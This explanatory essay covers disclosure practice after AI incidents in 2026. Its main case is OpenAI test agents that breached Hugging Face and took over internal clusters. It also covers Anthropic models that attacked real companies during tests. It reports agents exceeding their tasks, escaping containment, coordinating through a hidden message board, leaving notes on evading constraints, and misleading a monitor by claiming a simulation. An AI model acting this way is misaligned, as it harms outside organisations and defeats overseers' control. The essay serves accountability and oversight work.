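> We are confident that OpenAI models were behind the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, because both companies found the same credentials, server name and outside account. The models were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions. We think they were probably just trying to complete the test (about 80% likely), based on the [number] of [number] transcripts we have read so far. Agents also exchanged messages with each other, which we did not intend, and we do not yet know how much this contributed. We have not compared the two models' behaviour or finished checking whether agents accessed other organisations. Nobody outside OpenAI has reviewed our explanation. We will publish an update here on 28 July, even if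 we have little to add.

Only OpenAI could have filled in the number of transcripts, and the 80% is a placeholder for the estimate its investigators would have agreed on. A percentage is better than "moderate confidence" because readers interpret such phrases differently. The estimate applies only to the models' motive. OpenAI had much better evidence that its models were involved, and giving one level of confidence for the whole statement would have made their involvement look less certain than it was.

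The rewritten version is longer and harder to quote, and some readers would have found an 80% estimate less reassuring than "all evidence suggests". But OpenAI ended up doing almost everything this version would have committed it to. The company published an update on 28 July, and its August report still explained the intrusion as a by-product of models trying to solve their tests.

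## What may be withheld, and how to say so

Even a developer that wants to be open about an incident has good reasons to leave some things out. Most of these reasons apply only for a limited time, and a company can misuse any of them to withhold facts that are merely embarrassing.

| Ground | What it justifies leaving out | For how long | How a company can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws | The product's name and how the flaw works | Until users have had time to install a fix | Staying silent about the whole incident until the fix is ready |
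| Attack methods | Steps, code and prompts that others could reuse | Until defences are in place, which can take years | Calling every technical detail dangerous |
| Identity of affected parties | Their names | Until they agree or go public themselves | Hiding how many there are |
| Trade secrets | Details a competitor could copy | While they remain secret and valuable | Removing details that explain the failure |
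| Personal data | Names, private messages and account details | Usually for good | Hiding which team made a decision |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit | No fixed limit | Sending ordinary fact-finding through lawyers |
| Liability | Admissions of legal fault | Until the claims are over | Leaving out facts that victims need |

### Unpatched software flaws

Security researchers usually handle flaws through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both wait to publish until the maker has reproduced the flaw and released a fix. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Finders often set a deadline so that the maker can't delay forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

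OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 6 July, ten days after OpenAI's agents began using it to gain administrator rights. On 27 July JFrog published an advisory that matches OpenAI's description of the flaw, along with 12 others. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, the catalogue entry for one of those 12, credits an OpenAI employee with the discovery.

The advisory for the first flaw gives one sentence on what the flaw allows, the affected versions, and the version that fixes it. Customers can act on this, and it gives attackers little help. But it doesn't mention that anyone had exploited the flaw, which customers would want to know when deciding how urgently to upgrade. JFrog's blog post of the same day, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), does disclose that OpenAI's models had exploited flaws in Artifactory. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but those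 running Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade it themselves.

Agents had been exploiting another Artifactory flaw since 9 July, according to OpenAI. JFrog did not publish that flaw until 12 August, and it affected a version that JFrog had told customers on 27 July to install. At least one flaw from the incident was therefore still unfixed when the two companies named the product. Naming it was reasonable, because customers needed to install the fixes that already existed and JFrog rated the remaining flaw only medium severity. But a developer should decide separately for each flaw what to withhold, since one incident can involve several.

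Attackers can also learn from a fix by comparing the old and new versions of the software. JFrog published a fix for a critical Artifactory flaw on 28 August, and by 2 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Nothing links that flaw to OpenAI's agents, but the case shows why a developer should wait after a fix before explaining how an attack worked. Project Zero normally waits 30 days. OpenAI's technical report explained the first flaw 30 days after JFrog's advisory, but the August one after only 14.

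### Attack methods and the cryptography statement

Some weaknesses have no quick fix. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, users have to move to different methods. The companies recommend the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and are not affected by the findings. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

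The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

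Keeping the December methods secret is easy to justify, since people can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attacks work. Hiding the timelines is harder to justify. Exact dates might reveal something about how quickly a model can find such weaknesses, but giving only the month of each discovery would still let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported them "promptly". The statement also sets no date for reconsidering what to publish, though the companies could have promised to do so once they had moved their own systems.

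Secrecy can also do harm before anyone confirms that information is being withheld. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) described speculation that AI labs were holding back cryptography results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, the labs confirmed that they were withholding findings. By then, conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

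The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of such findings but argues against slowing the research itself. Delaying publication makes sense because people who run affected systems may need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. But cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a commercial interest that the article discloses.

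The distinction is sound, but Goldwasser's point about adversaries also applies to secrecy. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding them protects people only for a while, and the companies should use that time to get people to switch. Goldwasser's case for open scrutiny also suggests that someone outside the companies and the government should check the claim that the new standards are unaffected. Independent cryptographers could do this in confidence.

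### Affected organisations and personal data

OpenAI's technical report calls one affected company "Organization 1". Agents used exposed credentials to get into a user's account at the company and stored files there from 9 to 13 July. Because the report uses the same label throughout, readers can follow what happened without knowing the company's name. METR also left out some search terms that named services nobody had publicly connected to the incident.

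Affected organisations should usually decide whether to disclose that they were affected, since publicity can attract other attackers before the cleanup is finished. The main exception is when an organisation won't warn customers who are at risk. The developer should then alert those customers or an authority. The number of affected organisations should be public from the start. OpenAI's report refers to "limited instances" of access to other companies' systems, although OpenAI had given a figure of four accounts on four services in July.

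A report can usually leave out personal data permanently, because the public rarely needs to know whose messages or passwords an agent read. The public still needs to know how many people were affected and what kind of data was involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation itself requires a company reporting a breach to tell the regulator, where possible, approximately how many people were affected.

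Employees deserve privacy too, but a report can describe their decisions without naming them, and readers can still see where the process failed. OpenAI states in its report that "on-call response staff" advised in June that there was no need to stop the test, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

### Trade secrets and the METR redactions

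When METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, OpenAI agreed that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from their report, even if that information was neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. The two sides worked together on wording to mark the redactions. OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August, the last of them two days before publication.

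The published notes mostly give intellectual property ("IP") as the reason for the redactions. OpenAI removed figures about the scale of the tests, part of a method for estimating missing data, and part of one agent's name, which METR replaced with "[big]". It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. That is the most important redaction, because anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour needs to know how OpenAI trained it.

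A company can often protect a trade secret by giving a less precise figure. For example, METR's report describes some agents as having a "large remaining budget" without giving its size. OpenAI could have said roughly how many times larger the budget was than in its products, so that other developers could judge whether their own tests carried a similar risk.

OpenAI also limited how much of the models' raw written reasoning METR could quote. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 raw excerpts, but the public version could include only thirty. METR chose which thirty to keep and paraphrased others in curly brackets, marking the parts it was unsure about. METR left out at least one excerpt because it could not interpret the text well enough to paraphrase it.

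Developers often keep raw reasoning private because competitors could use it to train their own models. This is a good reason to withhold thousands of transcripts, but a competitor would learn little more from 100 short excerpts than from 30. Removing only the sensitive passages would have served the same purpose better. Exact wording matters when readers judge motives, because a paraphrase could easily favour one interpretation. One agent that recognised the attack was outside its task wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent might have been making an excuse, or it might have taken its peers' behaviour as a sign that the attack was acceptable.

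### What a redaction statement can assure

The cover page of METR's report states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This is useful because the investigators had seen the material before OpenAI removed it. They could not honestly have published that sentence if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it. A company that wants such a statement therefore has a reason to let investigators note its redactions.

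But the assurance covers only redactions that the report doesn't mention. The ones it does mention may be very important, as the one about training probably is. The assurance is also limited to METR's conclusions about seven agreed questions. A detail that didn't matter to any of those questions could still matter to a security engineer or a regulator.

The redaction statement also cannot cover material that OpenAI never supplied. OpenAI separately attested that the transcripts it provided were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence of redaction in them. METR also used random samples of messages to check how complete its data was. These checks are better evidence than the redaction statement that METR had most of the relevant material.

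Investigators can also hold back on their own. METR says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and METR edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure is a reason to trust it more. But a sentence that investigators soften themselves does not count as a redaction, so readers can't learn about it from the summary statement.

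A stronger arrangement would allow redactions only for listed reasons and let a regulator keep the full version. Someone without a working relationship to protect could then check whether each redaction was justified.

### Legal privilege and liability

After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators, which under American law can help keep the investigators' report from people who sue. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company can withhold its lawyer's memo about a stolen password but can't claim that the theft itself is privileged.

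*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020) made the limits clearer. The bank Capital One already had a contract with the security company Mandiant when it discovered, in 2019, that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans. Its outside lawyers then signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work for them. When customers sued, Capital One argued that Mandiant's report was protected.

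A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers' lawyers. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that the report had ordinary business uses.

The ruling gave customers access to valuable evidence, but it also gave other companies a reason to write and share less. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report, and restrict who inside the company can see the findings. The engineers who have to fix the problem may therefore never get a full written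 explanation of it.

The same could happen with AI incidents. OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike, a security company, among experts "retained to assist counsel". Hiring experts this way can strengthen a claim of privilege. The listing does not show that OpenAI withheld anything as privileged, and the company published a 37-page report of its own.

A company can avoid much of the problem by running two investigations. The retailer Target did this after its 2013 breach: one team established what had happened and another helped its lawyers. In 2015 a court largely upheld Target's claim of privilege over the second team's work. An AI developer could do the same and publish the first team's findings but keep its lawyers' assessment of the legal risk private.

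Fear of liability alone justifies withholding much less. A company can reasonably avoid calling itself "negligent", because that is for a court to decide. But it should not leave out when the break-in began or which passwords its agents took, since victims may need those facts to prevent further harm. Lawsuits can last for years, so waiting for them to end would make many safety lessons useless.

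### Marking what is missing

OpenAI's own technical report does not identify what it omits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that it did not include the prompt given to the agents, any code, or real examples of their messages. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the prompt. Its staff had shown some of the messages at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier, so it had no need to keep those secret.

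OpenAI may simply have thought that these details were unimportant. A short note would have settled the question. A developer could write, for example:

> We removed 12 passages from this report. Six describe a software flaw that its maker expects to fix by 1 October, and we will restore them 30 days after the fix. Four describe how we trained the model. Two name an organisation that asked us not to identify it. Outside investigators have read all 12 and believe that two of the training passages are important for understanding the cause.

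## Correcting the first account as evidence comes in

Much of OpenAI's preliminary statement of 21 July changed over the next five weeks. The company added dated updates to the page on 28 and 29 July, gave more details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report on 26 August. Reporters published some of the new facts before OpenAI announced them.

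### How OpenAI's account changed

In this table, "narrowed" means a later version covers less than the first seemed to. "Extended" means OpenAI added events, dates or organisations.

| Claim | First version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it | OpenAI's models (21 July) | The same, with the matching evidence from both companies (26 August) | Confirmed |
| Number of models | "A combination", including two that it described (21 July) | Two in the Hugging Face intrusion (26 August) | Narrowed |
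| The unnamed model | A "pre-release model" (21 July) | A research prototype never meant for release (28 July) | Reversed |
| Other services | None mentioned (21 July) | Four accounts on four services (28 July) | Extended |
| Investigators | OpenAI and Hugging Face (21 July) | Also CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research (29 July) | Extended |
| Communication between agents | Not mentioned (21 July) | A message board that began in May (5 August) | Extended |
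| OpenAI's own systems | A step on the way to the internet (21 July) | Administrator access to a cluster (5 August), in a separate chain of events (26 August) | Extended |
| Route to the internet | Through OpenAI's research systems to a machine that was online (21 July) | By using the package server as a relay (26 August) | Reversed |
| Detection | "Discovered" internally (21 July) | Linked to Hugging Face only after contacting it (5 August), with signs in late May and on 27 June (26 August) | Narrowed |
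| Other serious activity | None found (28 July) | True of other companies, but not clearly of OpenAI's own systems (26 August) | Narrowed |

OpenAI handled the correction about the unnamed model well. The term "pre-release" had suggested that the model was about to go on sale, at a time when OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In its update of 28 July, OpenAI referred to the earlier wording and explained what the model was.

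OpenAI said in the same update that it had deactivated the prototype. The technical report adds that staff found another version from the same model family the next day and shut it down. It also says that the third model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's claim that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face still holds, but people worried about Astra would have wanted to know that a related model had attacked OpenAI's systems.

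The change in OpenAI's account of how the models reached the internet is much harder to notice. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report says the agents got online by making the package server send requests for them. They took over the research cluster on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and OpenAI says the takeover did not contribute to the intrusion. The first statement seems to have merged two episodes, and OpenAI never pointed out the difference.

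The claim about detection also needed a correction. On 21 July OpenAI described how a model had found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had actually discovered activity on OpenAI's own systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, after contacting the company.

OpenAI took longest to disclose the earlier warning signs, reporting the late May observations and the 27 June alert 36 days after its first statement. Reconstructing what agents had done across several months was slow, and SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using AI to search more than 7 billion logs. But OpenAI knew about the June alert and the server takeover that its responders found on 5 July without that search, because its own staff had investigated both. It could have mentioned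 them in July, even if it did not yet know how they related to Hugging Face.

On 26 August OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that they "should have". In the second wording, OpenAI admits a failure rather than just a missed opportunity. Axios quoted the first, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) used the second.

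### The severity claim of 28 July

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had involved a "platform-level compromise". By then the company knew its models had also broken into its own research systems. In the first hours of 20 July, according to the OpenAI technical report, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also acted to close the route agents had used to gain control of a research cluster.

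The sentence is accurate if "other activity" means attacks on other companies. The update's next bullet point is about accounts on outside services, and logging in to one customer's account is much less serious than taking over the service's servers. The August report supports this reading because it describes access to customers' accounts and applications at other companies but no takeover of those companies' platforms. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) also presented the update as news that more outside organisations were affected than OpenAI had first reported.

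The sentence is misleading if "any other activity" includes what the models did inside OpenAI. There, agents took over a research cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets. They also set up network connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. No customer data was affected, so this was arguably less severe than breaking into another company, but the agents gained a comparable level of access.

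*OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, shows how readers could misread OpenAI's update. It reported on 29 July that OpenAI had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents and was presenting the breach as an isolated event. OpenAI's update did not go that far, since it also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", but its sentence about "any other activity" made the mistake easy.

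In August, OpenAI wrote that the actions against its own infrastructure "were not part of" the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If they were separate, the July sentence about "other" activity should have covered them. OpenAI could reply that it considered the break-in to its own systems part of the same incident, and its first statement did mention that models had moved through its research environment, but that reply would contradict what it wrote in August.

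The company may also have wanted to finish securing the cluster before telling anyone. That would justify leaving out the details, but not making a broad claim that seemed to rule out the event. OpenAI could have limited the sentence to what it had checked: "We have found no other company whose platform our models compromised." Better still, it could have added that models had also gained administrator access to some of its own research systems, and that details would follow.

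### What Reuters reported first

On 24 July, Reuters gave the first public account of agents leaving notes, in a story that Aaj TV carried as *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Three people told Reuters about notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had not recognised its role in the hack until after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when Reuters asked what they were.

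The August report confirms most of the Reuters story, including the dates of the intrusion and OpenAI's late discovery of its own role, but it also shows at least one mistake. Reuters wrote that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, but OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. Reuters also underestimated how early the trouble began. It reported a gap of at least a week between the first signs and OpenAI's discovery, but staff had seen signs in May.

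A source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI describes no such case in its report, and the claim remains unresolved.

Companies have a reason to answer vaguely, because correcting one detail can seem to confirm the others. But the vague answer left readers unable to tell which parts to doubt. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post responding to the Reuters story, said it was tempting to read the notes as evidence that agents were colluding, and asked OpenAI for more details. OpenAI did not publicly explain the notes until Black Hat, twelve days after the story.

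Reuters also broke the news about Modal on 28 July, after Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told it that an agent had hacked a Modal customer. OpenAI's update that day did not name Modal.

On 31 July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had found more cases of agents escaping containment (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). Two people familiar with the investigation said the company was looking into these cases too. Reuters could not find out how many there were, or when and how they happened. One source said the escapes were limited and none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the 28 July update, in which the company said it was reviewing "broader activity from our models".

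Most readers would not have understood from that phrase that OpenAI had found further escapes. The source's reassurance was also doubtful if applied to the whole year. The update had already disclosed access to a few outside accounts during other tests. The August report adds that on 26 May, during unrelated research, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and a small relay application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. The source may have meant only the newly discovered cases, but OpenAI could have clarified this with one sentence on its page.

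### The Black Hat talk

On 5 August, two OpenAI employees, alignment researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton, gave the fullest account so far. They described the message board and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and said that agents had taken over the package server in an earlier incident around 4 July. They also showed excerpts from the agents' written reasoning.

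*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the organisers had invited OpenAI to speak and that the company did not put the new information in a blog post or written report. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that the incident's complexity made it important to share what had happened and what the company had learned.

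Giving the talk was better than withholding everything until 26 August, because security staff could start preparing for groups of cooperating agents three weeks earlier. But anyone who missed the talk had to rely on a video, released the next day, or on other people's summaries, which differed.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the research model behind the intrusion was already being tested on 7 May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the video to describe two models and wrote that training on the "highly persistent" one did not begin until 11 June. If Willison's dates are right, Axios attributed an earlier model's actions to the later one. Willison also wondered whether OpenAI had meant a training run rather than a test, and the August report confirms that the May events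 happened during training.

Forlini, citing another outlet's report of the talk, wrote that agents first attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, then turned to Hugging Face when they didn't find what they needed. This resembles the merged version from 21 July, which OpenAI dropped three weeks later. A visible correction on the original page could have prevented the mistake.

The accounts also made OpenAI's response in early July sound more deliberate than it was. The rebuild wiped the message board by accident, and the leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed. But Axios wrote that the company had "cleared the message board", Willison listed deleting the messages among its actions, and Forlini wrote that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut down the operation. Restarting the tests on 7 July would look much more reckless if those leaders had just found and deleted a message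 board full of hacking advice.

On 25 August the original incident page still had no entry for the facts disclosed at Black Hat. It stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, and it did not mention the message board or the takeover of the cluster.

### How to mark a correction

Hugging Face's account changed too. In its first notice, the company left open whether the intruder had reached customer data. On 27 July, it reported in its technical timeline that agents had accessed five customer datasets. Dubach lists several later edits to the timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company corrected the length of the attack, which lasted about four and a half days in total but only two and a half inside its own systems. On 30 July, it clarified that the makers of ExploitGym had not been involved in OpenAI's test and softened its description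 of the datasets as answer keys.

Dubach argues that such changes don't show that the reporting failed, but that making them silently would be a failure. That seems right, because readers who acted on the old version need to see what changed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its post on 29 July to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. Modal customers who had read the earlier version had good reason to want that correction pointed out.

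A developer should date every change to its account of who was harmed, which model was involved, when events happened, what it knew, or why it thinks they happened. It can fix spelling mistakes without a note. If it gives facts in a talk or to a reporter, it should add them to the incident page the same day, because people will look there for the current version.

The old wording should stay on the page, with a short note beside it that links to the update. OpenAI preserved the record by keeping its original text and putting the updates above it, but someone who follows a link to the original paragraphs can still read "pre-release model" without noticing the correction. A public version history also helps. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July links to GitHub, where readers can compare versions, but few customers will do that to find out whether their data is at risk.

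The company should also give the reason for each change, since readers will treat different kinds of change differently. OpenAI added accounts on other services because it found new evidence, which is normal in an investigation. The correction to "pre-release" fixed unclear or mistaken wording, while the merged account of the route to the internet looks like an error of fact. If a company repeatedly corrects facts it should have known from the start, readers have reason to be more careful with its next statement.

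OpenAI could have corrected its claim about detection on 5 August like this:

> **Correction, 5 August.** On 21 July we wrote that our security team had discovered this activity internally. Our monitoring detected activity on our own systems on 19 July. On 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face about stolen credentials, we learned that the activity was connected to the company. The original sentence combined these two events, and we have left it in place and marked it. We are still checking whether staff saw earlier signs.

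The last sentence would have prepared readers for the 26 August disclosures and made it harder for OpenAI to leave those signs out of the final report.

Finally, the developer should tell the people who relied on the earlier version. Affected organisations and regulators need a direct message, since they may have used the first account to decide what to investigate. Security companies and public agencies that issued alerts should get one too, because their readers may never visit the developer's page. For everyone else, a mailing list or news feed is enough. Even a well-publicised correction will miss some readers of the first version, but it will reach more of them than an unannounced edit.

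Corrections should also reach incident databases. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary dated 31 July. According to the summary, escaped agents caused breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, "though no agents left OpenAI's network". These claims contradict each other. The summary seems to have combined the Hugging Face intrusion with the source's reassurance about the other escapes, and a researcher who counts incidents from such entries would carry the mistake into new work.

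## Searching old test records and counting incidents

A developer's first account can also get the number of incidents wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests. On 9 September it reported a fourth, which had happened in January, before any of the others.

### Anthropic's two searches

In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have accessed the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, four of them against the same company.

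In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation when they found a set that the July search had left out. The models in these runs also had internet access, and one run contained the fourth incident. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from agents that other agents had started, and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

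| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | No, it ran out of computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
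| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | No, it kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The January incident began when the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the task impossible, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model tried to quit, but a fault in the test setup prevented it, and it tried seven more times. It then looked for other routes and found an open internet connection. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model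 tried to stop.

One of the earlier incidents also turned out to be more severe than first reported, which a count of incidents would not show. Anthropic's July account of the Opus 4.7 attack did not mention that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### Leaving records out and overlooking incidents

Searchers can miss an incident because they never look at the record, or because they look at it and don't notice the incident. Anthropic missed the January incident because it never looked at the record. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts had initially missed the case, which sounds as if the transcript had been among them. SecurityWeek correctly explained that the transcript came from a separate batch.

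The two errors need different remedies. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the January incident, but comparing them with a full list of tests might have, especially since Irregular had built the tests in all four incidents.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also overlooked incidents in the records it did search. The wider search is reassuring because it found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. But four cases are a small test, since a search that found only half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic's staff also knew what these four looked like when they designed the search.

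The initial scan could also have missed incidents. An attack on a developer's own internal network, like the one on OpenAI's research cluster in July, might not leave any public web address in the transcript.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the July incidents, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model had written that everything around it was simulated. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic used a different tool for the wider search, which did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a similar weakness could hide other cases.

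Public bodies that search transcripts for cheating are more open about this kind of error. The UK AISI checks its automated monitor against examples people have already identified, to estimate how many it misses, and calls its results lower-bound estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported. It warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

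A report on a search should therefore say which collections of records the developer searched, what dates they cover, how it selected them and what it left out. It should also say who or what read them, and how many known examples that reader caught. Anthropic's July statement gave the number of runs but not the method of selecting them, so readers could easily assume that it had checked every run with internet access. The company could have added something like this:

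> An AI agent selected these 141,006 runs because they may have had internet access. We have not yet compared the selection with a full list of our tests, so it may be missing some runs. In a trial, our search found [number] of [number] known cases of unauthorised access.

### What 6 in 141,006 means

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, even if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise. Counting incidents instead of runs gives 2.1 per 100,000.

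The January incident brings the total to seven runs, but the seventh was not one of the 141,006, so the rate is not 7 in 141,006. A correct calculation would add every run in the missing batch to the denominator. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. This rate is lower because the denominator includes a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, some of which are logs of helper agents rather than separate runs, and not because the models behaved any better.

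None of these figures measures the chance of an incident in ordinary use, because few customers would combine the conditions of the runs that led to the incidents. In those runs, testers had told the models to carry out an attack and wrongly told them they had no internet access. The cyber safeguards were off, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Safeguards would also stop some of this behaviour in released products, according to tests that Anthropic published in September. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents from the July report. A safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have stopped two of them, but only 7% of the research model's actions.

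This makes the same kind of break-in less likely in ordinary use, but customers' agents can cause other harm, such as deleting files, that a search for break-ins does not count. To estimate how often such harm happens, a developer would have to search a sample of ordinary sessions, as far as its privacy rules allow.

The July rate of 4.3 per 100,000 can also understate how often the behaviour occurs in the conditions that provoke it. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that models could not solve within the rules, and had another AI system try to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic acknowledges that these rates are probably too high for real tests, but the July rate would be far too low for a test with an impossible task and an open internet connection.

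### How the severity threshold sets the count

On 26 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who gave a much larger number, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Axios called them "security incidents" in its headline, but the count covered any case in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", including failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some came from tests designed to make models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

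The story is therefore compatible with Anthropic's total of four, which covers only break-ins at outside organisations and anything as serious. It also shows that developers see far more misbehaviour than they publish. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies each do hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If the real count were 20,000, that would be 4% of 500,000 runs, but only 0.004% if there were as many runs as transcripts in Anthropic's search.

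METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a higher threshold. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR scores each case on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

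The 44 cases are a selection, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting from a quick review. Two more came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes about its models' failures, and it would be penalized for that if companies were ranked using this list. METR also warns that companies could have failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

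The effect of the threshold is easy to see in a larger collection. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers complaints about AI agents from public forums and uses an AI classifier to label them. Nobody has verified these user reports.

| Least serious cases counted | Number of reports | Share of all reports |
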